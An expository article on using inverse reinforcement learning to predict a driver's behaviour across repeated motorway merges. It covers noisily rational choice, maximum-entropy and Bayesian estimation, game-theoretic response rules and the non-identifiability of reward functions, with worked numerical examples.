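# Predicting Human Behaviour Across Repeated Episodes from Inferred Reward Functions, with Driving as the Main Case

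## Rewards, episodes and the argument for prediction

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that estimate a reward function from a record of what someone did. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action, with higher numbers for those the observer thinks the person prefers. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a computer starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Researchers on automated driving use the estimated function to forecast behaviour. If they know roughly what a driver wants, they can compute what she will probably do next, including in situations where nobody has observed her.

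### The merge

Suppose an automated car joins a motorway by the same ramp every weekday morning, and the same commuter is usually coming up in the lane it has to enter. She either closes the gap and goes ahead or yields and lets the car in. The car's software has to predict which she will do before the ramp ends. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) give nearly the same example, a vehicle "merging past the same commuters", as a case where people's behaviour keeps changing as they watch the machine.

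Traffic rules do not always settle who goes first. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) reuses data from a simulator in which pairs of people approached a merge where neither had right of way. They could not talk, so they had to negotiate the order by how they moved their cars. A wrong forecast can also be harmful. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner that will merge in front of a driver to make her slow down, which is a good plan only if she does.

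The *state* is what the model tracks at one moment. For two cars on a road, *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) uses each car's position and heading. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) also includes their velocities and the boundaries of the road and lane. An *action* is what a driver does at that moment, given as a steering angle and an acceleration, so "pass" and "yield" each stand for a sequence of actions. An *episode* is one interaction with a start and an end. Here it runs from the moment the cars can affect each other until one of them is ahead in the lane. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Most IRL work combines these in a Markov decision process, a model in which the present state and action determine the probabilities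 of the next state.

The reward function usually has a simple form. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a weighted sum:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

Here s is the state and a is the action. Each φ is a *feature*, a quantity that an observer can measure, such as speed, the gap to the other car or the distance from the lane edge. Each w is a *weight*, a number that sets how much the feature counts. A commuter with a large weight on progress and a small one on the gap will tend to pass, while one with a small weight on progress and a large one on the gap will tend to yield.

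People do not always take the best action by their own lights, or at least they do not appear to. The usual remedy is the *noisily rational model*, in which better actions are exponentially more probable. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward that the driver can expect if she takes action a now and carries on from there. The odds of passing against yielding are then

P(pass) / P(yield) = exp(β · [Q(s, pass) − Q(s, yield)])

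where β measures how reliably she picks the better action. Only the difference between the two totals matters. If they are equal she is as likely to pass as to yield, and if β is very large she practically always does whichever is better. Versions of the model differ in what they put in the exponent. Mun and colleagues use the features of the present moment, whereas Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the reward of a whole route.

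The noise stands for several things. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, lists sources including randomness in the choice itself and information that the person has and the observer lacks. If the commuter yielded because she saw brake lights that the automated car's sensors missed, her yielding would look like a lapse even though it was sensible.

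### Copying a policy or inferring a reward

An engineer who wants only a forecast could skip the reward and use behaviour cloning, the standard way of copying a policy. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to fit a function from states to actions, given recorded pairs of the two. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares it with IRL, using the example of driving across a city. A cloned policy reproduces the expert's right turn at a particular junction but can fail at a junction the expert never visited. An IRL method infers what the expert's routes have in common, perhaps higher speed limits or fewer stop signs, and can then plan a new route with the same features.

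In their 2000 paper on IRL, Ng and Russell gave a different reason for preferring the reward function. They wrote that it "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than the policy does (quoted in Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). For example, the road map that Ziebart and colleagues used with their Pittsburgh taxi data has over 300,000 segments. A policy for it needs turning probabilities for every pairing of segment and destination, some ninety billion in all, since a driver bound for the airport turns differently from one bound for the centre. The reward function describes a route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate or number of hard left turns, and uses the same weights on those counts for every destination.

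But a reward function is shorter than a policy only because it is written in terms of a few features. If it gave every state and action a separate number, it would be at least as long as the policy. The claim that rewards are compact therefore assumes that a few measurable quantities capture most of what drivers care about, which could be false.

The other advantage is *transfer*, which means using a reward estimated in one set of situations to predict behaviour in others. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the argument that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function remains usable because one can plan again with it. Economists have long relied on similar reasoning. Rawat and Rust describe the case of Denmark, where the very high tax on new cars has varied too little for past sales to show what a cut would do. Researchers estimated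 buyers' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what the same buyers would do under different taxes.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a reward can "in principle" transfer to unseen dynamics. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route and activity choice, adds that the learned reward must capture a stable preference rather than an incidental feature of the city or the sensors. According to the same review, cloning is appropriate where the new situations stay close to the recorded ones.

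The commuter uses the same ramp, with the same speed limit, every morning. If nothing else changed, a record of how often she yielded at each gap would predict her yielding about as well as any reward function. Inferring a reward is useful when something is different, such as rain, a lorry behind her, or an automated car that has started to drive differently.

### The argument in four premises

The case for predicting her next episode from an inferred reward can now be set out as an argument.

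1. In the past episodes she was noisily rational for some reward function. If she yielded out of habit, or because she had not noticed the car, the fitted weights describe a preference that she does not have.
2. The past episodes determine that reward function well enough. If they do not, two reward functions that fit every recorded merge equally well may give opposite forecasts for the next one.
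3. Her reward function is the same in the next episode. If she is late this morning and cares more about progress, the calculation gives the behaviour of a driver with yesterday's priorities.
4. Her response rule is the same too. If she has come to expect the automated car to brake for her, she may pass where the calculation has her yield, although she wants exactly what she wanted before.

These premises imply that applying the response rule to the estimated reward function gives the approximate probability that she will pass. The *response rule* is how a person turns a reward into action, and it includes her beliefs, her planning and her expectations of the other driver. The second premise raises the problem of *identification*, which is whether the data single out one reward function or leave several that fit equally well. The third premise is the *constancy assumption*, which can mean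 several things depending on what has to stay constant.

How well the reward must be known depends on what changes. Rawat and Rust show that two reward functions can imply the same policy under one set of transition probabilities and different policies under another. As long as the merge works as it did before, two such rewards give the same forecast. But the automated car is part of the commuter's environment, so a software update that makes it drive more boldly changes the results of her actions. Rewards that predicted the same behaviour every previous morning may then predict different behaviour.

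The response rule is easy to overlook because most calculations use a fixed formula for it and fit only the weights. Yet changing the rule can change the predictions even when the reward function stays the same, as an example from Ziebart and colleagues shows. A driver has three routes to her destination, all with the same reward, and two of them share their opening stretch. If she chooses among whole routes, each has probability one third. If she chooses turn by turn, comparing the best route available after each possible turn, the separate route has probability one half and the other two have a quarter each.

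The last two premises are also hard to separate in practice. In the model of Mun and colleagues, a driver who comes to see the automated car as defensive puts more weight on progress and less on safety. Under that description her weights have changed, so the third premise fails. Someone else might hold her weights fixed and say that she now expects the car to give way, in which case the fourth premise fails instead. The observer sees the same change from yielding to passing under either description.

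Much of the earlier work on automated cars that influence drivers assumed most of this. According to Sagheb and colleagues, the game-theoretic methods assume that the robot knows the human's reward function or can estimate it beforehand, and that the human will always react in the same way. Mun and colleagues accept that such assumptions may be sufficient for a single encounter but reject them for repeated ones.

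Together, the premises are roughly sufficient for the conclusion, but they are not necessary. A wrong reward function combined with a wrong response rule can still reproduce what a driver does, as long as the errors offset each other and the circumstances don't change. Accurate forecasts under familiar conditions are therefore weak evidence that the premises are true, and forecasts that stay accurate after conditions change are better evidence.

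### Three things called prediction

Researchers use the word "prediction" for at least three tasks, and only one of them needs the whole argument.

One task is to predict the rest of the current episode. For example, the commuter has already eased off the accelerator, and the planner has to predict her next few seconds. This requires only the modest assumption that her reward function stays the same for the length of a merge, and what she has done so far is evidence of what she intends. In their work on human behaviour modelling, Ziebart and colleagues predicted a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. They started with a prior probability for each destination and used Bayes' rule to raise it if the route so far made sense as the start of a trip there. The unknown in that calculation is the goal, but the weights came from earlier trips, so even this task relies partly on past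 episodes.

An inferred reward function can also be used to predict a different driver's episode. Arora and Doshi suggest learning the safety and speed preferences of a "typical driver" from recorded trajectories of cars on entry ramps. This requires different people to have similar preferences, rather than one person's preferences to stay constant. The Pittsburgh study by Ziebart and colleagues is mostly of this kind. They collected twelve weeks of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers and fitted a single reward function to the pooled trips, assuming that the weights do not depend on the destination. They then tested it on trips they had left out of the fitting. Success in such a test supports a claim about the drivers as a group, but every one of the 25 could still have changed during the twelve weeks, provided that the changes roughly cancelled out.

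Predicting the same driver's next episode requires all four premises. Ziebart and colleagues mention this task as an extension of their method, in which a route recommender would adjust to a single user by passively observing her. Amin, Jiang and Singh study a related problem called repeated inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts for one human through a sequence of tasks. The agent receives a demonstration whenever its choice surprises her, and it tries to keep the number of surprises low. Demonstrations can reduce later surprises only if some of what she wants carries over from task to task.

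Prediction at the merge is also difficult because the commuter remembers earlier episodes, even though each new morning puts both cars back where they started. Sagheb and colleagues describe an automated car that moves into a human driver's lane, with software that predicts she will slow down. The prediction is right for the first few encounters, but after several she may accelerate instead, to get past the car or to keep it out.

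## Estimating a driver's reward and computing the next episode

Predicting the commuter's next merge takes two calculations. The first estimates the weights in her reward function from her past merges, and the second uses those weights to compute the chance that she will pass. In practice the first includes the second, because an observer can judge a set of weights only by computing the behaviour they imply and comparing it with what she did.

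### Maximum-entropy IRL

The maximum-entropy method, which Ziebart and colleagues applied to the Pittsburgh taxis, assigns a reward to each trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions in an episode or trip. Adding up each feature along a trajectory τ gives its feature totals, f₁(τ) to fₖ(τ), and the trajectory's reward, R(τ), is the weighted sum of these totals.

Ziebart and colleagues start from a result of Abbeel and Ng. If a model of the driver has the same expected feature totals as the driver herself, it earns the same expected reward as she does, whatever her true weights are. But many probability distributions over routes share those totals, and some of them favour one of two equally good streets for no reason. Ziebart and colleagues therefore take the distribution with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread one that still matches the totals. It has the form

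P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all possible trajectories. A route whose reward is higher by one unit is about 2.7 times as probable. The factor β of the noisily rational model has disappeared into the weights: doubling every weight leaves the driver's trade-offs as they were and makes her more consistent.

The best estimate is the set of weights that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. The logarithm of P(τ) is R(τ) − log Z, and the slope of log Z with respect to a weight turns out to be the expected total of that weight's feature. The slope of the average log-likelihood is therefore

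slope for wᵢ = observed average of fᵢ − expected average of fᵢ

If the taxi drivers covered more interstate miles than the current weights predict, the weight on interstate miles should go up. The algorithm is a loop:

1. Guess the weights.
2. Solve for the policy. Working backwards from the destination, add up exp(reward) over all the ways of finishing the trip from each state. The probability of an action is its share of that sum.
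3. Working forwards from the start, use the policy to compute how often the driver would visit each state, and from that the expected feature totals.
4. Raise the weights of features whose observed totals exceed the expected ones, and lower the others.
5. Go back to step 2 until the totals agree.

Steps 2 and 3 avoid listing every route, which would be impractical because the number of routes grows exponentially with their length. When each action has only one possible outcome, as turning into a street does, the loop can't get stuck at a local maximum of the likelihood that is lower than the global maximum.

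In the merge example, suppose that passing saves the commuter two seconds, each worth w to her, and that the risk of passing reduces her reward by 3. Yielding has a reward of zero, and passing has a reward of 2w − 3. She has passed twice and yielded once, for an average saving of 1.33 seconds. With an initial estimate of w = 1, the model's probability that she passes is 0.27, and the expected saving is 0.54 seconds. Her actual average is 0.80 seconds higher, so a step size of one raises the estimate to 1.80. The expected saving is then 1.29 seconds. After a few more rounds, w settles at 1.85, where the model's probability of passing is two thirds, matching her observed frequency.

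Weights like these give the rate at which a driver trades one feature of a route for another. Ziebart and colleagues converted theirs into seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour. They found, for instance, a penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment in addition to the penalty for its length, which counts against routes made of many short roads.

The route formula works less well when an action can have several outcomes, as accelerating towards a closing gap can. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues handled this by assuming that such randomness has little effect on behaviour. Without that assumption, their formula is too optimistic, because a very good but unlikely outcome can make a risky action look attractive. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, makes each choice depend only on what the driver has seen so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal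 Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

### Bayesian IRL

An estimate of 1.85 is more definite than three merges can justify. Bayesian IRL keeps a whole distribution over reward functions. It starts from a prior, p(R), and multiplies it by the probability of the recorded actions under each candidate. In the notation of the noisily rational model,

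p(R | data) ∝ p(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

where each factor is proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a)) and Q assumes that she acts optimally afterwards.

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) trace the method to Ramachandran and Amir, who in 2007 drew random samples of reward functions from this distribution. Sampling is slow because computing Q for each candidate reward requires solving the planning problem again. Bajgar and colleagues instead estimate a distribution over Q directly. They can then calculate an action's reward in one step, by subtracting the discounted value of the best next action from the action's Q. Their method is the first in Bayesian IRL to learn from raw pixels, and they also tested it on a simulated motorway.

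A distribution over rewards lets the forecast average over all the rewards that remain plausible. If those rewards lead to different predictions for the next episode, the forecast falls between them.

### Why continuous driving needs an approximation

A taxi's route is a list of road segments, and the computer can visit every segment in turn. A merging car's position, heading and speed vary continuously. A grid can approximate these values, but Rawat and Rust note that a grid with N points in each of d dimensions has Nᵈ states. Two cars with four numbers each make eight dimensions, and twenty points in each would give about 26 billion states. The loop recomputes Z for every new set of weights, so it would have to sweep that grid many times.

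Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoid the grid by considering only trajectories close to the recorded one. Write u for the recorded sequence of actions and r(u) for its total reward. Near u they replace r with a quadratic function that has the same slope g and the same curvature H (the matrix of second derivatives). The exponential of a quadratic is a bell curve, whose integral has a known formula, so Z no longer requires a search over everything the driver might have done. This is the Laplace approximation, and it gives

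log P(u) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π

where d is now the number of action values in the trajectory. If the recorded trajectory is at a peak of the reward, g is zero. If it is on a slope, the first term is negative and the weights look less likely. The second term favours weights that make the peak sharp, because a driver with a sharp peak would seldom do anything else.

A case with one action shows how the estimated weight depends on a driver's steadiness. Let the reward be −w(a − a₀)², where a is the commuter's acceleration and a₀ is the acceleration she prefers. The maximum-likelihood estimate of w is one divided by twice her mean squared deviation from a₀. If that mean is 0.25, the estimate is 2, and if it is 1, the estimate is 0.5, so she seems to care more about her preferred acceleration when she keeps closer to it.

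The logarithm in the formula may be undefined if the current weights put the recorded trajectory in a valley of the reward function. To avoid this, Levine and Koltun start with an artificial feature that bends the reward downwards everywhere, then gradually remove it as the weights improve. Their method also requires features with smooth derivatives, actions with deterministic outcomes and episodes of fixed length. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) instead uses sampled trajectories.

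In a driving simulator, Levine and Koltun recorded 13-second demonstrations of an aggressive driver who cut off other cars, an evasive driver who kept clear of them, and a tailgater. They fitted a more flexible, nonlinear reward to each style and compared the resulting paths with demonstrations they had held back. Paths from the aggressive reward averaged 158.1 km/h, against 158.2 for the human, and those from the tailgating reward averaged 97.5 km/h, against 115.3. These averages show that the rewards captured driving style, though less exactly for the tailgater. They don't test whether the rewards predict what a driver does at a given moment, because they are taken over whole paths.

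The local approximation requires only that no small change would have improved the trajectory. Levine and Koltun present this as an advantage, since a skilled driver may take every turn perfectly on a poorly chosen route. But in the merge, passing and yielding are separate local optima. From a smooth, well-executed yield, the method can infer how the commuter likes to brake and how much room she likes to leave, but very little about why she yielded.

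Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018), in *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by splitting the prediction for a ramp merge into a discrete decision and the trajectory that follows. They use the Levine-Koltun formula to fit a separate cost function (a reward with its sign reversed) to the trajectories for each decision. The features include speed, acceleration, jerk, distance to other cars and courtesy, which they define as the extra cost that a manoeuvre imposes on the other driver. They let the feature weights differ between decisions, reasoning that a driver who has settled for merging behind may care more about comfort and less about speed. A second model covers the discrete choice, and in it a decision's probability rises exponentially as its cost falls. Z is easy to compute here because it sums over only a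 few decisions, and the model's weights follow the same observed-minus-expected rule as before.

### A driver who responds to the car's plan

Sun and colleagues also make the prediction conditional on what the automated car will do. The planner that merges in front of a driver to slow her down needs such a prediction. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) describe the driver model it uses in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*. They collected demonstrations in a simulator, where people drove among several automated cars that followed precomputed routes, and fitted the weights with the Levine-Koltun method.

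Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, rebuilt the model and tested it on German motorway recordings, where it reproduced the human's manoeuvre in only 40% of cases. They also wrote out the main features, which are simple, as equations. In the table, v is the car's speed, y is its position across the road and c is a constant that sets the width of a curve.

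| Feature | Formula | Role in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | (v − desired speed)² | Negative weight: deviations cost reward |
| Lane | exp(−c · (y − lane centre)²) | Positive weight: highest in the middle of the lane |
| Road edge | exp(−c · (y − road edge)²) | Negative weight: the cost grows near the edge |
| Collision | A two-dimensional bell curve centred on the other car | Negative weight: the cost grows as the cars get closer |

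The original also has features for the driver's control inputs. In all versions, the researchers choose the features in advance and estimate only the weights from the data.

To predict the driver, Sadigh and colleagues assume that she knows the car's plan for the next few moments and makes the best reply to it. If x is the present state, u_R the robot car's planned actions and u_H the human's, then

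u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

and the car chooses

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

The car's plan appears twice in the second expression, once for its direct effect and once for its effect on her. A car that treats her as a moving obstacle leaves out its effect on her and merges behind her. A car that includes this effect can merge ahead because it expects her to brake. The car plans over a short horizon and repeats the calculation at the next time step.

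This is a nested optimisation, since judging any one plan for the car means first solving for hers. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, mentions the nesting as the added complexity of such methods. Sadigh and colleagues avoid solving her problem afresh for every small change of plan. At her best reply the slope of her reward is zero, and after a small change in the car's plan it must be zero again. If each plan were a single number, this would give

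change in u_H* per unit of u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R) / (∂²R_H/∂u_H²)

Suppose the car moves towards her lane by an amount u, she slows by an amount a, and in suitable units her reward is −a² − (u − a)². The first term represents her dislike of slowing, and the second her dislike of not responding to the intrusion. The formula gives −2/(−4), or one half, so she slows by half a unit for each unit of intrusion. The planner can use this derivative to find the slope of the car's reward and follow it to a better plan. Sadigh and colleagues do this with a standard routine called L-BFGS.

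The same paper estimates what type of driver the car has met while the encounter is going on. There are two types, attentive and distracted. Sadigh and colleagues made the distracted type by hand, taking the fitted driver and reducing her weight on avoiding collisions. After each action the car updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in a type ∝ old belief × P(observed action | state, car's plan, type)

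When the car learns from a driver, the paper again assumes she responds noisily, with the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its reward. This differs from the rule the paper uses when the car plans, which assumes the same driver responds perfectly.

The car can also act to learn the driver's type. An attentive driver and a distracted one behave much alike while the car stays in its lane, but the attentive one reacts if the car edges towards her. Sadigh and colleagues therefore add a reward for reducing the car's uncertainty about the type. They tested this with eight people in a simulator, who either watched the road or played a game on a phone. The estimated probability of "attentive" averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones, and the estimates were more accurate when the car probed in this way. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*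 (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) combined the offline and online estimates, added a general formulation of the encounter as a game, and extended the estimation from driving style to the driver's intentions.

The 2016 paper assumes that the driver's type does not change during the interaction. Its discussion acknowledges that the type might change, and that the car might cause the change. For example, a defensive driver might become more aggressive when the car probes her.

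### Leaders, followers and simultaneous moves

In game theory, this driver is the follower in a Stackelberg game. The leader commits to a plan that accounts for the follower's best response, and the follower then responds that way. Sadigh describes this structure as an approximation that makes the game between the two cars efficient to solve. On a real ramp, however, the commuter sees only the start of the car's manoeuvre. She may also expect the car to react to her, which gives her a reason to close the gap early.

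*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) criticizes the earlier models for treating the human as "a pure follower". The car still leads in its own planner, but the human responds noisily to the car's current action at each time step. Other designs have to settle which car leads. *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2022) uses a fixed rule, while the controller in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes the role as an input. Two drivers at a merge without right of way have no assigned leader, and they may be negotiating who leads.

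If neither driver sees the other's decision before making her own, the moves are simultaneous. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices (or of probabilities over choices) in which neither driver could do better by changing only her own. A quantal response equilibrium also assumes simultaneous moves but treats both drivers as noisily rational. Each driver's probabilities follow the exponential formula given the other's, and both conditions must hold at once. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020) leaves the order of moves to the modeller, who should fit it to the traffic situation.

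The choice between these rules can matter as much as the weights. Suppose that the commuter values a second at 2, so that passing gains her 4 before risk is subtracted. The risk of passing is 5 if the car presses on and 1 if it hangs back, so passing is worth 1 less to her than yielding in the first case and 3 more in the second. Suppose also that the car has matching incentives, so that pressing on earns it 3 if she yields and −1 if she passes, while hanging back earns it nothing. A car that leads will press on, whether her replies are exact or noisy.

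| Response rule | Chance that she passes |
|---|---|
| Follower, exact best reply | 0 |
| Follower, noisily rational | 0.27 |
| Simultaneous, Nash equilibrium | 0, 0.75 or 1 |
| Simultaneous, quantal response equilibrium | 0.62 |

The Nash row has three entries because the game has three equilibria. In two of them, one side always goes and the other always gives way, and in the third, each side goes with probability 0.75. The rewards don't determine which of the three will occur.

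A mistake about the response rule also makes the estimate of the reward wrong. If the commuter plays the quantal response equilibrium, she passes 62% of the time. An observer who assumes she is a noisily rational follower facing a car that always presses on can explain that rate only if 2w − 5 is about 0.5, and so concludes that a second is worth 2.75 to her, when its true value is 2. The error won't affect predictions while the car behaves as it always has, but the observer will overestimate how often she passes if the risk changes and she can see what the car is doing.

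### The merge worked through

For a full calculation, return to the noisily rational follower and let the car make the same visible approach every morning, so that the risk of passing is 3. The commuter is either patient, with w = 1, or hurried, with w = 2, and before the first morning the two are equally probable. Passing beats yielding by 2w − 3, which is −1 if she is patient and 1 if she is hurried. Her chance of passing is

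P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2w − 3)))

which gives 0.27 for the patient driver and 0.73 for the hurried one. Their chances of yielding are 0.73 and 0.27.

Over three mornings she passes, passes and yields. The probability of that record is

- if she is patient, 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.053
- if she is hurried, 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.144

Since the priors are equal, the probability that she is hurried is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.053) = 0.73. To predict the fourth morning, weight each type's chance of passing by the probability of the type:

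0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27 = 0.61

The belief and the forecast develop as follows.

| Record so far | Probability of "hurried" | Predicted chance of passing next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pass | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Pass, pass | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Pass, pass, yield | 0.73 | 0.61 |

So far the reward function has added little. Simple counting gives a forecast that she passes two times in three, or 0.67, and three mornings are too few to show which forecast is better.

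Now suppose that it rains on the fourth morning and the risk rises to 4. Passing beats yielding by −2 for the patient driver, who passes with probability 0.12, and by 0 for the hurried one, who passes with probability 0.50. The forecast becomes

0.73 × 0.50 + 0.27 × 0.12 = 0.40

The count is still two in three, because it does not account for the risk and she has never met the car in the rain. The single estimate of w = 1.85 from the maximum-entropy loop gives 0.42, so averaging over rewards or picking the best one makes little difference here. The forecast depends more on the assumption that a unit of risk cancels a unit of reward in the rain as it does in the dry. The three mornings cannot test this assumption, and a different reward that fits them equally well could give a different forecast.

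The forecast also depends on the noise in the response rule. If drivers always made the exact best reply, a patient driver would never pass and a hurried one would never yield, so neither type could have produced her record. If the modeller assumes noise when learning her type but exact replies when predicting, as in the 2016 model, the forecast probability that she passes on a dry fourth morning would be 0.73, the probability that she is hurried. In the rain, a hurried driver is indifferent between passing and yielding, so the forecast would depend on how the modeller breaks ties. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* breaks them in the leader's favour, which here would mean that she never passes.

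Multiplying the three probabilities relied on the constancy assumption. The product 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27 is the probability of the record for a driver whose w was 2 on all three mornings. No term in the calculation represents a driver who was hurried on Monday and Tuesday and patient on Wednesday. Using the belief about those mornings as the belief about the fourth relied on the assumption again. The other methods also rely on it. Levine and Koltun multiply the probabilities of separate demonstrations, and the maximum-entropy loop averages the feature totals of all the trips before making any comparison.

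Under this assumption, the order of the mornings makes no difference. Yield, pass, pass gives the same 0.61 as pass, pass, yield, although an observer might well think the first driver was growing bolder and the second more cautious. Confidence also grows with the length of the record, whether or not the assumption is true. After twenty passes and ten yields, the probability of "hurried" would be above 0.9999 and the forecast for a dry morning would be 0.73, but a commuter who was hurried on about six mornings in seven and patient on the others would typically produce the same record.

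## Whether past behaviour determines the reward

In the calculation for the commuter's merge, the modeller considered only two rewards, w = 1 and w = 2. Premise 2 of the argument for prediction, that past episodes determine the reward function well enough, can fail even when data are plentiful. If an observer watched the commuter long enough to know her policy exactly, meaning the probability of each action in each state, many different reward functions would still fit it.

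### Rewards that fit equally well

Turning the noisily rational model around, with β absorbed into the reward, gives

log [P(a | s) / P(a′ | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

The observer has only the left side. As Rawat and Rust point out, it contains only differences in Q, the long-run total reward that follows from an action. These differences don't show how much comes from the action's immediate reward and how much from later rewards.

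*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) calculates how much of the reward function a policy leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy determines only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to one, so n numbers remain free, one for each state. The paper proves that these are the long-run values of the states, and that for any choice of values, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy.

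If r is a reward that fits, then so is

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (expected h(next state)) − h(s)

where h can be any function of the state and γ is the discount factor, which shrinks later rewards relative to earlier ones. The extra terms work like a loan. The driver receives γ · h(next state) now and pays h back one step later. Over a whole episode everything cancels except −h(starting state), as long as h is zero at the end, and that amount is the same whatever she does. Ng and colleagues described this construction, reward shaping, in 1999.

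For example, a driver at a fork takes the left road to X 73% of the time and the right road to Y otherwise. Perhaps the left road is worth 1 to her because it runs along the river, and she doesn't care where she ends up. Or perhaps reaching X is worth 1, and she doesn't care which road she uses. Either way, going left is worth 1 more than going right, which gives the observed 73%. Without discounting, shaping turns the first reward function into the second if h is −1 at X and 0 everywhere else. The reward for taking the left road falls from 1 to 0 because shaping adds h(X) to it, and the reward at X rises from 0 to 1 because shaping subtracts h(X) from it.

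Now engineers rebuild the junction so that the left road leads to Y and the right road to X.

| Reward function | Chance of left, old junction | Chance of left, new junction |
|---|---|---|
| The left road is worth 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Reaching X is worth 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

No amount of watching the old junction could have told these two apart.

Shaping would do no harm if the observer recalculated it for the new junction. Taking the right road would then give a reward of −1, reaching X would cancel this with a reward of +1, and the driver would still prefer left, just as if the left road were worth 1. The problem arises when the observer stores the reward as a fixed list of values for each action in each state, because the list doesn't separate the part of a value that belonged to the road from the part that belonged to the place it used to lead to.

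Modellers often get a single answer by fixing part of the reward in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a common way to do this, which is to choose an anchor action and treat its reward as known in every state. In the merge calculation, the anchor action was yielding, with a reward of zero, and the estimate was w = 1.85 for a commuter who passed two times in three. Suppose yielding really has a reward of −1 for her, because she has to brake. Then w = 1.35 explains the same record, since the reward for passing exceeds the reward for yielding by 0.7 in both cases (2 × 1.35 − 3 + 1 = 2 × 1.85 − 3 = 0.7). In the rain, the risk of passing rises to 4. If braking on a wet road lowers her reward for yielding to −2, her chance of passing stays at two in three, while the observer who set yielding at zero predicts 0.42.

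Writing the reward in terms of a few features also narrows the choice of reward functions. If the only feature is arrival at X, the reward can't include a preference for the left road, and a single weight fits the record. But the answer is unique only because the modeller limited the features, and if the list is wrong, the observer still gets a single answer, which is wrong.

Equivalent reward functions are guaranteed to predict the same behaviour only while actions have the same effects as before, but an inferred reward was supposed to be useful when those effects change too.

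### Preferences and mistakes

The discussion so far assumed that the response rule is known. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without knowing it. They call the response rule a planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. Every reward function can explain the commuter's behaviour if she has a suitable planner, because a planner may ignore the reward and return the recorded policy. She might want nothing and drive by fixed rules. She might even want collisions and always choose the action that serves this aim worst. That last explanation negates both a sensible reward and a sensible planner, and the two negations cancel, leaving the policy unchanged.

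Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't exclude these contrived ones when they measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program. Given a program for any planner and reward, a few extra lines can compute the policy and add a planner that always returns it, which gives a contrived pair. Adding two minus signs gives another and takes just as little code.

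They also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the shortest one, since it has to specify which of a person's quirks are errors and how large each error is. This argument is less convincing, and they leave its conclusion as a conjecture. Human behaviour is complicated, so even its shortest description may be long, and that description could still be the sensible one. This objection doesn't affect the point about minus signs, because a sensible explanation and its negative have about the same length. Watching the commuter on more roads doesn't help to tell them apart either, since the negative explanation matches her behaviour on all of them.

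For forecasting, though, a wrong explanation of the commuter's behaviour is harmless if it matches what she does on every road. It would be dangerous in a machine that adopted the inferred reward and tried to satisfy it, which is the use that most concerns Armstrong and Mindermann. A forecast can go wrong when two explanations fit her past behaviour but predict different responses to a change. Suppose she yields because she overestimates the automated car's speed, but a noisily rational model attributes her yielding to caution. If the car begins to display its speed, she will pass more often, but the model will predict no change.

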